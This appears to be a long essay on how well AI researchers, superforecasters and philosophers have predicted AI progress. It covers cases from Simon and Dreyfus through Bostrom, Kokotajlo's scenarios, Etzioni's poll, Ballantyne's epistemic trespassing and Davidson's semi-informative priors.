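So far we can only score forecasts of smaller steps towards human-level AI. The best-known test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 and finished shortly before ChatGPT came out. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks made forecasts, argued in teams, and then forecast again.

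One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had scored at gold-medal level.

The experts gave the right outcome nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups did badly. The Brier score, a common measure of error, squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. On this question the experts score (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters about 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

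When the institute reviewed the tournament in 2025, it found the same pattern in three other AI questions, about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups had expected slower progress. Across all resolved questions, including those on subjects other than AI, superforecasters and experts did not differ significantly in accuracy.

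So technical knowledge seems to have helped on AI in particular. It is hard to say how much, because there were only four questions and the rapid improvement of language models decided all of them. And some of the tournament's AI experts were specialists in the risks of AI rather than people who build the systems.

More recent evidence points the same way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. This is one writer's scoring, and he includes himself among those who underestimated progress. But by his scoring, the company leaders,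 who had the most inside information, were the most accurate, even though they have an obvious interest in talking up their products.

Over a longer period, researchers' errors look more mixed. The 2016 respondents expected AI to need until about 2050 to match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. In November 2025, about 25 years ahead of that forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its system had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. But of 18 narrower tasks with comparable forecasts across the surveys, researchers in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15, so by the later researchers' estimates, most of the 2016 forecasts for these tasks were too early.

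Individual researchers have been too early as well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. Hinton later explained that he had been talking only about reading images, which is one of a radiologist's tasks.

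Some cautious forecasts have also held up. Walsh describes a March 2016 poll in which Oren Etzioni asked fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive. None of the 80 who replied chose "in the next 10 years". That decade has passed, and they were right, though most of the public would probably have said the same.

Most resolved questions are about benchmarks, on which AI has improved faster than on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI that it handles much shorter research tasks than influential forecasts imply. He thinks the gap is widening. If he is right, people who underestimated progress on benchmarks may not have underestimated progress toward human-level AI by nearly as much, since human-level AI has to do ordinary work too.

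### The Wright brothers and Fermi

There is an older argument that the people building a technology are poor judges of how near it is. Yudkowsky used it in his 2017 essay on the missing fire alarm. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and in December 1942 he oversaw the first one. If Wright and Fermi couldn't tell, the argument goes, an AI researcher who feels AGI is decades away may be equally mistaken.

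Both stories are more or less true, but they are less damning than they sound, because each man made a reasonable guess without one crucial fact, which he then helped to discover. Wilbur Wright made his remark after a summer of disappointing glider trials. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel and found that the published figures they had been relying on were wrong. We know about the remark because Wilbur told the story at his own expense in a 1908 speech. Fermi wasn't estimating a date. He gave his 10% before anyone had established whether splitting a uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others, and experiments soon suggested that it does.

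The larger weakness is that these cases were chosen because they are striking. A fair test would need a list of people who tried to build something new, including those who failed, with what each of them expected at the time. The list would include Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who believed in 1903 that his flying machine was ready. It fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights took off. The list would also include Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

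With Langley and Simon included, the examples show that builders can be badly wrong in either direction, especially when the outcome depends on something nobody has discovered yet. They no longer show that builders generally think success is further away than it is. In 2017 that was a useful reply to researchers who were sure AGI was far off. By late 2026 many of those closest to the most capable systems were saying it was near, and the more relevant warning for them is Langley, who thought success was closer than it was.

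## How well have philosophers judged what AI would do?

Philosophers have seldom predicted when human-level AI would arrive. More often they have argued about what machines could ever do, or what the methods of their day could do. It helps to judge these claims separately, because a philosopher can be right that a method will fail but wrong that nothing else will work. This was true of Hubert Dreyfus, who began arguing with the founders of AI in the 1960s.

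### Simon's predictions and Dreyfus's reply

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that machines could already think, learn and create. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. It also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

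The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the speech in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*. He wrote that anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet in his own time should never make negative predictions.

By late 1967 no computer was close to winning the world chess title. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. In 1996 a program settled an open question in algebra, the Robbins problem, which is a fair candidate for the theorem Simon predicted. His predictions about music and psychology are harder to score. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, two psychologists, quote Simon as saying that any program that simulates human thought is itself a psychological theory, but even on that generous reading, most psychological theories never took the form of programs. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and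 Simon, 1998), an email exchange with a professor who wanted the reference, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Newell also worked with the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to assess its AI work after his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, put them in touch. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, went through the field's results and repeatedly found early success followed by years of little improvement. Simon and Newell's chess program lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. Researchers had quickly produced an automatic dictionary for translation, but after ten years and about $16 million of government money, they still had no good translations. In 1960 the creator of a geometry program wrote that hardly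 any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

Dreyfus then tried to explain the pattern by arguing that a program can use only information that someone has made explicit. Suppose a chess program has to determine whether a piece is in danger. That depends on what defends it, who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is coming, and some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. The program plays crudely if the programmer keeps the definition simple, but if he tries to include everything, the definition becomes circular and the program cannot play at all. A human player avoids the problem by leaving "danger" vague and sharpening it only as far as the position requires. Dreyfus thought language worked the same way, because each word gets its meaning from a context made up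 of other words.

On this basis he sorted intelligent activities into four groups and said how far digital computers could get in each.

| Activity | Examples | Dreyfus in 1965 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Computers can do it | Correct |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, elementary logic | Computers can do it | Correct |
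| Complex formal systems | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Only to a small extent | Wrong on chess by 1997 and on go by 2016 |
| Activities without fixed rules | Riddles, translating by meaning, recognising distorted patterns | Out of reach | Wrong, since programs now do all three |

Deep Blue's definition of danger was crude by Dreyfus's standards, but the machine could examine some 200 million positions a second. The go program AlphaGo and today's language models got around his argument in another way. They learned from examples, by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, instead of being given definitions of danger or any other word. What they learned is vague and sensitive to context, as Dreyfus said it would have to be.

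In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, criticized Dreyfus for treating his inability to imagine how a particular algorithm would work as a reason to believe that no algorithm would. By then an MIT program called Mac Hack had beaten Dreyfus at chess.

Dreyfus has a partial defence. He was criticising programs made of explicit rules, and researchers eventually had to abandon those for most of what he said they could not do. He even quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on the need for a computer that would naturally handle patterns and vague similarities, which describes a neural network fairly well. But both men thought this might take a different kind of machine, and neural networks run on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus (1972) went further in *What Computers Can't Do*, arguing that there were reasons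 in principle why digital machines could never fully achieve AI. He never claimed that human-level AI was impossible, however, because he allowed that someone might build an intelligent agent out of parts sufficiently like a human being's.

One of his smaller suggestions held up for a time. He thought that a chess player would be a formidable opponent if a machine could calculate the variations the player found interesting. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

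For someone making plans in 1965, Dreyfus was a better guide than Simon to the next twenty years, but a worse one to the next sixty.

### Who looked more reliable at the time

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compare Dreyfus with the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They included Shannon and the designer of an important IBM computer, and their proposal was careful and well structured. Dreyfus had no background in AI and was rude about people who did. Armstrong and colleagues write that the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by any reasonable test, but Dreyfus turned out to be more reliable.

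The paper repeats the mistaken comparison of experts and non-experts from Armstrong and Sotala's earlier work, but its case studies do not depend on it. Outsiders are usually wrong, and the paper does not recommend trusting them, but it suggests that the researchers of 1965 should at least have treated Dreyfus's analysis as possibly right and watched to see whether the cycle of excitement and disappointment continued. He knew the AI literature well and many of his claims were testable, both signs that he was worth reading.

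Only part of Dreyfus's success came from philosophy. A good journalist could have compared the promises with the results. Philosophy did explain why language would be so much harder for machines than logic, which the Dartmouth group seems not to have expected. But Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, had also seen this, writing in 1960 that the remaining problems were "very hard indeed". Philosophy also led Dreyfus to his largest mistake, his belief that AI had permanent limits.

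### Predictions from the Chinese room

In his 1980 Chinese room argument, John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following written instructions, without knowing any Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. He concluded that a computer following the same instructions would understand none of it either, though he accepted that it might behave exactly like a person. His argument therefore puts no limit on what AI can do, so it seems an unlikely source of forecasts.

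Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless extract three predictions from the intuitions behind it:

- Philosophical progress on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who think that simple symbol-manipulating programs understand things are mistaken, and their approach will fail.
- Other things being equal, a team that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that uses ordinary programming.

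They judged the first two correct and the third too early to call, which seems generous. Their evidence is that researchers moved away from symbol manipulation. This supports the claim that the approach would fail, but does not show that philosophical progress helped anyone design its replacement.

The prediction about brain-like components now looks doubtful too. Armstrong and colleagues imagined the two teams racing to pass a Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at once and then say which was human. Participants picked GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a persona, 73% of the time. Its design borrows loosely from the brain, but it is a program on conventional chips, and Searle argued that even a program that simulated a brain neuron by neuron would understand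 nothing. A five-minute chat is an easy test, though, and one could say that the more brain-like programs won.

### Bostrom's and Chalmers's dates

Two philosophers did discuss when advanced AI might arrive. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student, set out a case for expecting superintelligence within the first third of this century, or by about 2033. He estimated that matching a human brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If computers kept improving at the usual rate, the fastest would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher between 2015 and 2024. He thought the software could come from neural networks that learned roughly as brains do, guided by advances in neuroscience.

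The hardware forecast was very good. The fastest supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005 and 10¹⁷ by 2018. But nobody had human-level AI in 2018, so the computing power he estimated it would need was not sufficient to produce it. He was right to bet on neural networks, though engineers have improved them mostly by experimenting and scaling them up, with less help from neuroscience than he expected.

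Bostrom's deadline of 2033 is still seven years off. The Metaculus medians put superintelligence before then, while the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey do not give even odds of human-level AI until well after it. Bostrom added a note to his paper saying that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence by 2033 less than a 50% chance, but that people should take the possibility seriously. If it arrives in 2032, he will deserve credit for raising the possibility early, but not for predicting it, because he never said it was more likely than not.

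David Chalmers was more cautious. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he argued that human-level AI will arrive before long, that AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and superintelligence soon after that, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. One of his reasons for expecting human-level AI was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should in time be able to produce it too.

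In this argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so nothing that has happened since 2010 could have refuted it. Chalmers also gave his own estimate, saying that he would be surprised to see human-level AI by 2040 but thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. Human-level AI will probably arrive by 2040 according to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but probably not according to the expert panel's. His estimate was similar to those AI researchers gave in surveys over the next few years.

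### A proof that it can't be done

Other philosophers have argued that human-level AI will never arrive. In 1961, J. R. Lucas tried to show with Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines. Armstrong and colleagues point out that his argument doesn't limit how well a machine can perform. The most they can get from it is a weak prediction that advanced AIs will have trouble with self-reference.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They say human intelligence is an ability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system that keeps changing as it interacts with its surroundings. They argue that no mathematics we have can model such a system adequately, and that since computers can only run mathematical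 models, no computer can equal human intelligence.

The main reply is that a machine doesn't need to model the brain to match what it does. Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though its engineers had no mathematical model of how he thought. Being unable to predict what a brain will do next doesn't mean we can't build something that does the same jobs, just as one person can replace another at work without being able to predict what the other would have said.

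Landgrebe and Smith can answer that chess has fixed rules and most human work doesn't. Conversation, they argue, is so open-ended that no sample of past conversations will prepare a machine for the next one. Their view is close to Dreyfus's but easier to test. In a 2019 paper, they argued that a computer could not, for mathematical reasons, master human dialogue well enough to pass the Turing test. The San Diego result counts against them, although a harder test than five-minute chats is possible. Waiting can also never confirm that human-level AI is impossible, because we would equally expect years without it if it were possible but difficult.

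### The poll of 2012–13

The examples so far are individual philosophers. The closest thing to a comparison of groups is the poll in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. It went to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living AI researchers. Respondents gave the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, under the poll's fairly undemanding definition.

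| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% (median) | 50% (median) | 90% (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most-cited researchers | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The philosophy conference's median date was 2048, two years earlier than the most-cited researchers' 2050. With samples this small, that difference is negligible. Those working directly on general AI, most of whom did technical work, stood out from the other groups. By later forecasts, both 2048 and 2050 look too late by about the same amount.

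Philosophers gave fewer than half of the conference group's 43 responses, since only 20 of the 170 responses in the whole poll came from people who named philosophy as their main discipline. Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of the medians. These made up 16.5% of all responses to the 90% question, and they do not report which groups gave them.

Some sceptics refused to take part. Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. The pollsters wanted to know whether people who had not replied were more sceptical than those who had. They pressed 28 non-respondents from the philosophy conference and the most-cited list to answer, but only three did.

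The two groups expected human-level machines at roughly the same date but differed about what would happen afterwards. On average, respondents from the philosophy conference gave a 35% chance that the machines would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity, compared with 21% among the most-cited researchers.

### A philosophy student who turned to forecasting

Daniel Kokotajlo was a doctoral student in philosophy before he left to work on AI forecasting. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the next five years.

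Much of Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story "What 2026 Looks Like" has proved accurate. He expected companies to tune large language models into chatbots, which people would enjoy but intellectuals would consider shallow. He guessed that by 2024 the largest training run would have used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, close to what the research group Epoch AI later estimated for the largest models of that period. He also expected AI to match expert players at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but in November 2022 Meta announced a system that played at about that level. His political predictions were less accurate. In the story, AI-driven propaganda and censorship have by now split the internet into separate ideological territories, including one each for the Western left and right. The actual internet has not divided so neatly.

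His later scenario, *AI 2027*, makes more numerical predictions. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario had AI agents scoring 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, when the best published scores were about 75%. The group later revised its 65% estimate to "more like 75%".

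Those two figures imply similar dates. In the scenario, AI becomes as good as the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months and happen in the spring of 2028. At 75%, it would happen in the autumn of 2027. Both dates assume a constant pace, which is a strong assumption, particularly since AI speeds up its own development in the scenario. Still, an error of a year or less would be small compared with Simon's error of thirty years.

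The forecasters did this grading themselves, which is a reason for some caution. Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess 172 statements about 2009 from a book Ray Kurzweil published in 1999, and 42% of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true". But a review Kurzweil commissioned marked 102 of 108 predictions correct. The AI Futures Project's grading looks more honest, since it found the project's own scenario too fast, but an outside panel might still reach a different figure.

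### The missing comparison

No one seems to have given philosophers and AI researchers the same dated questions and scored both groups on the answers. The poll of 2012–13 is the closest thing to such a test, but the answer to its main question isn't known yet. The rest of the evidence is a handful of cases known because they are famous. People remember Dreyfus because he was partly right when the experts were wrong, but few remember Michael Scriven, another philosopher, who announced in 1959 that machines were "already capable of a good game" of chess. Dreyfus quotes him as an example of how philosophers believed whatever they heard about AI. A fair sample would include many philosophers who, like Scriven, believed such claims, and probably many more who never predicted anything.

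It would also be hard to decide who counts as a philosopher and who as an AI researcher. Bostrom has a master's degree in computational neuroscience, Chalmers wrote his doctorate in an AI laboratory, and Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he wrote *AI 2027*. Simon, who had a doctorate in political science, predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

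## Which parts of the question can philosophers answer?

### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review about fears of superintelligence. He blamed much of the alarm on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and complained that Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of AI researchers. The article's subtitle recommended asking "the people who should really know", and Etzioni had run his own survey.

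AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 a leading AI association sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous one-question survey, using Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, on when we would achieve it. The association elects fellows for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Of the 80 fellows who replied, six expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years, 54 in more than 25 years, and 20 never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a category that included 92.5% of the answers. He concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat.

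Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had answered Etzioni's poll, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked whether AI was a threat. Bostrom had asked in his survey with Müller, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll, but he was worried. Bostrom even thought the researchers in his survey had put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell wrote that by Etzioni's logic we should ignore climate change too.

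Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still argued that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and that his article had provided some data.

Dafoe and Russell were right that the two surveys don't conflict, since the most-cited researchers in Bostrom's survey also thought it would take decades for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%. Their figure about danger is weaker than it sounds, because only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers replied. But the dispute was mostly about whether a danger more than 25 years off deserves attention now. The answer depends on how bad the danger is and how long it takes to prepare, and a career in machine learning doesn't make someone an authority on weighing them.

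Journalists had made the same appeal to AI researchers before. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander quotes a Popular Science article that described "genuine A.I. researchers" as not worried about superintelligence, and he responds with a list of prominent researchers who were. He picked them for their views, so the list shows that such researchers existed, but not how common they were. Deferring to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", would not have helped, because he didn't know when human-level AI would arrive either. David McAllester, one of the researchers on the list, remembered that when people asked McCarthy for a date, he used to say it was between five and five hundred years away.

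### The charge of trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne makes a more careful case against giving opinions outside one's field. He defines trespassers as people who are competent to judge in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. His best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace, and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat serious diseases. Medical researchers tested this and found no such effect. Philosophers trespass too. Reviewers complained that Colin McGinn had written a book about disgust without knowing the research on it.

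For Ballantyne, an expert needs enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A philosopher who realises that she lacks either has a reason to be less confident, unless she has a good defence. He considers three:

- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on her view.
- Her own evidence settles the matter.
- Her skills transfer to the other field.

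None of these helps much with the date of human-level AI, but machine-learning research obviously bears on it. To settle the matter from her own evidence, a philosopher would need something like the impossibility proof that Landgrebe and Smith claim to have. Philosophers would probably reply that their skills transfer, since they learn to assess arguments on any subject. Ballantyne doubts that skills transfer so easily, and he thinks that people who fail to transfer them often believe they have succeeded.

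He describes an old experiment in which schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target. When the experimenters changed the depth, the boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly than the others. The principle helped them because it applied directly to the new task, and training in logic may not apply so directly to forecasting AI. Even if a philosopher's skills do transfer, she lacks the field's evidence.

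This is a good argument against a philosopher who announces, after very little reading, that AGI will arrive in 2031. But she can still do a good deal. Ballantyne thinks it can be fine to investigate questions in another field, but objects to holding confident opinions about them. She can also make conditional claims, such as that if AI systems keep improving at a certain rate, they will reach a certain level by a certain year. Or she can learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when he learned enough neuroscience to judge whether it had shown free will to be an illusion.

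AI researchers may also be trespassing. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field, as with what killed the dinosaurs. When human-level AI will arrive seems to be such a question. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, lists AI, neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy among the subjects that bear on it. He says that no job or credential makes someone an expert on the date. He compares relying only on people who build AI to relying on solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

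If he is right, everyone who gives a date is partly outside their field, so everyone, including the researchers, should be less sure. This gives the philosopher no authority. Under Ballantyne's principle, she should lower her confidence in her own date, but she doesn't have to adopt the researchers' date. Choosing between experts is a separate problem.

### Whether Toby Ord was wasting his time

Even if a philosopher learns the field, people might still say that she should be doing something else, as someone said about Toby Ord in 2025.

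Ord had been writing essays on AI scaling, the study of how much AI improves as companies devote more computing power to it. One was about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Ord argued that this used computing power very inefficiently, and that much of the recent improvement in AI came from letting models compute for longer before they answered. If so, companies would have to pay for much of the improvement again each time someone used the model, and progress might slow.

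Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about philosophy and AI safety for many years, was glad that somebody had done this work but thought it a bad sign that it was Ord. Very few people have both philosophical training and a serious concern about AI risk. Ord put the number of philosophers engaged with AI safety or effective altruism at perhaps 50. Dai thought they should work on the philosophical problems in AI safety, such as what correct philosophical reasoning is and how an AI should combine the preferences of different users. He said that studying scaling is ordinary empirical research and that someone else would soon have done it if Ord hadn't. He gave Kokotajlo as another example of a philosopher who had gone into forecasting instead.

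In reply, another reader asked who that someone else would have been. Financial analysts and journalists had good reason to do the same analysis from the same public data, but apparently none had published it. Ord was puzzled by this too. He said he split his research time about equally between scaling and philosophy, and suspected the philosophy was generally more important. But with scaling he could see he was making progress, and people wanted the results.

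A philosopher who had moved into AI safety replied that more effort might not solve the problems on Dai's list. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the foundations of ethics, and few philosophers agreed with him at the end. Dai later made the more modest request that philosophers begin by explaining the problems to AI researchers, officials and the public.

Dai's argument is convincing only if someone else would have done Ord's work, which nobody can check. It also assumes that Ord could do the work, so it doesn't support the view that philosophers are incompetent to judge. A reader who thought Ord had concluded too much raised an objection that supports that view better. Published comparisons mix together changes in the underlying model, its training and the way it is tested, so it is hard to say which of them caused an improvement. Companies can also train new models on answers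 that older ones reached by computing for longer, so a gain that once required extra computation on every use may become permanent. To answer this objection, Ord would need evidence about models, which his training in philosophy wouldn't supply.

### Three questions that technical knowledge won't settle

Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think that we defer to technical experts too much. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society are mostly disagreeing about three questions:

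- Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we tell if we had achieved it?
- Over what periods can we sensibly make predictions about technology?
- Will technology grow exponentially, grow steadily or stagnate?

They say that science can't prove any answer to these questions, and they want many more political theorists and philosophers, including philosophers of history and technology, to join the discussion. They accept that the public has reason to defer to people with technical knowledge on some questions, such as whether present methods can keep scaling.

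Their subject is whether AI will be transformative, which is not quite the same as when it will reach human level. So we need to ask how the answer to each of their questions would change our estimate of the date.

Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that non-biological intelligence is impossible should give at least a 10% chance to human-level AI never arriving. The year by which she considers it as likely as not then moves from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of the dates she would give if it is possible (0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56). In most forecasts that is a few years later at most. And the doubts that Fisher and Severini have in mind, such as John Searle's, are about whether a machine could be genuinely intelligent, while most forecasts are about what machines can do. Searle accepted that a machine might do everything a person does.

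Some forecasts depend more than others on whether we could recognise human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute in effect asked its panel when most panel members would agree that AGI exists. A long argument over what counts as AGI would delay that date even if the technology were ready.

The choice of period mostly affects how confident forecasters should be. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams noticed early in the twentieth century that coal production kept doubling. He extended the pattern to technology and thought in general, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Ray Kurzweil starts his own curve at the Big Bang and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. The economist Daron Acemoglu limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years, and the philosopher Margaret Boden distrusts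 long-range forecasts of AI altogether. Boden's scepticism implies a very wide range of dates, including some early ones, rather than a late date.

The growth question affects the date directly. If research keeps getting harder, human-level AI will arrive later than today's trends suggest. Fisher and Severini cite a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that found research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. They also describe Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil who thinks growth usually follows an S-shaped curve and levels off. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of people. Internet use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising.

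Both examples are about measurements, so growth is the least philosophical of the three topics. Fisher and Severini are also wrong to say that people who expect AGI soon must believe in continued exponential growth. AI only has to keep improving until it reaches human level. An S-shaped curve that levels off just above that point would give the same date as a curve that never levels off.

They point out that about 68% of the people who answered Bostrom's surveys came from conferences run by the pollsters, so many respondents may already have taken AGI seriously. Bostrom had turned to surveys partly to avoid relying on arguments like Kurzweil's, but the respondents may have been relying on those arguments themselves.

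### Who can answer what

The date depends on several smaller questions, and different people are in a position to answer them.

| Part of the question | Who is best placed to answer | What it does to the date |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as human level? | Philosophers, together with whoever needs the forecast | Can move it by decades |
| Can machines reach that level? | Philosophers and computer scientists | Decides whether there is a date |
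| What probability should we start from? | Philosophers and statisticians | Sets a baseline, which evidence then changes |
| How much computation does the brain do? | Neuroscientists | Once moved it by decades, now much less |
| How fast are AI systems improving? | AI researchers and people who test the systems | Moves it by years or decades |
| What bottlenecks remain? | AI researchers, engineers and economists | Moves it by years or decades |

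The starting probability is the clearest example of a numerical contribution from philosophy. In 2021 Tom Davidson published a report for Open Philanthropy on what he called semi-informative priors. He asked what probability we should give to AGI if we knew how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in, but not how well they were doing.

In the simplest version, each year of AI research since 1956 counts as one attempt. Let p be the chance we would have given to success in the first year. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

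1 / (n + 1/p)

The estimated chance of AGI in the next year falls slowly with each year of failure. Davidson's central value for p was 1/300. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is (363/364) × (364/365) × … × (378/379), which simplifies to 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/379, or about 4%.

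With a p of 1/100, the same calculation gives about 9%, and with 1/1,000, about 1.5%. To choose between these values, we have to decide which past projects AI research resembles and how often such projects succeed. Philosophers and statisticians have long thought about such problems, and technical knowledge of AI doesn't help much with them. Davidson also tried counting attempts by researchers and computing power instead of by years. Both have grown quickly, so this raised the probability. According to Karnofsky, Davidson's central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

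Those figures are low because they ignore everything that AI systems can do. Karnofsky's estimates, which also used the other evidence available at the time, were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The comparison is inexact because he was estimating when transformative AI would arrive. But it suggests that most of his 2060 estimate came from evidence about AI and its costs rather than from the starting point, and there is far more such evidence today.

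Philosophers have also studied how much computation the brain does, although that isn't a philosophical question. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, published a report on how much computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. He drew on conversations with more than 20 experts, which is roughly what Ballantyne recommends to people who want to stop trespassing.

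Another Open Philanthropy report used Carlsmith's work to estimate the cost of training a model as large as a brain. Karnofsky read that report as implying about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055, so the brain estimate did affect a well-known forecast. The estimate is less informative now, because a single Nvidia H100, a chip on sale since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Even Carlsmith's upper figure would take only about a million such chips. If his lower figure is about right, this kind of computing power hasn't been the obstacle, and the date depends on how we train the models and what they learn.

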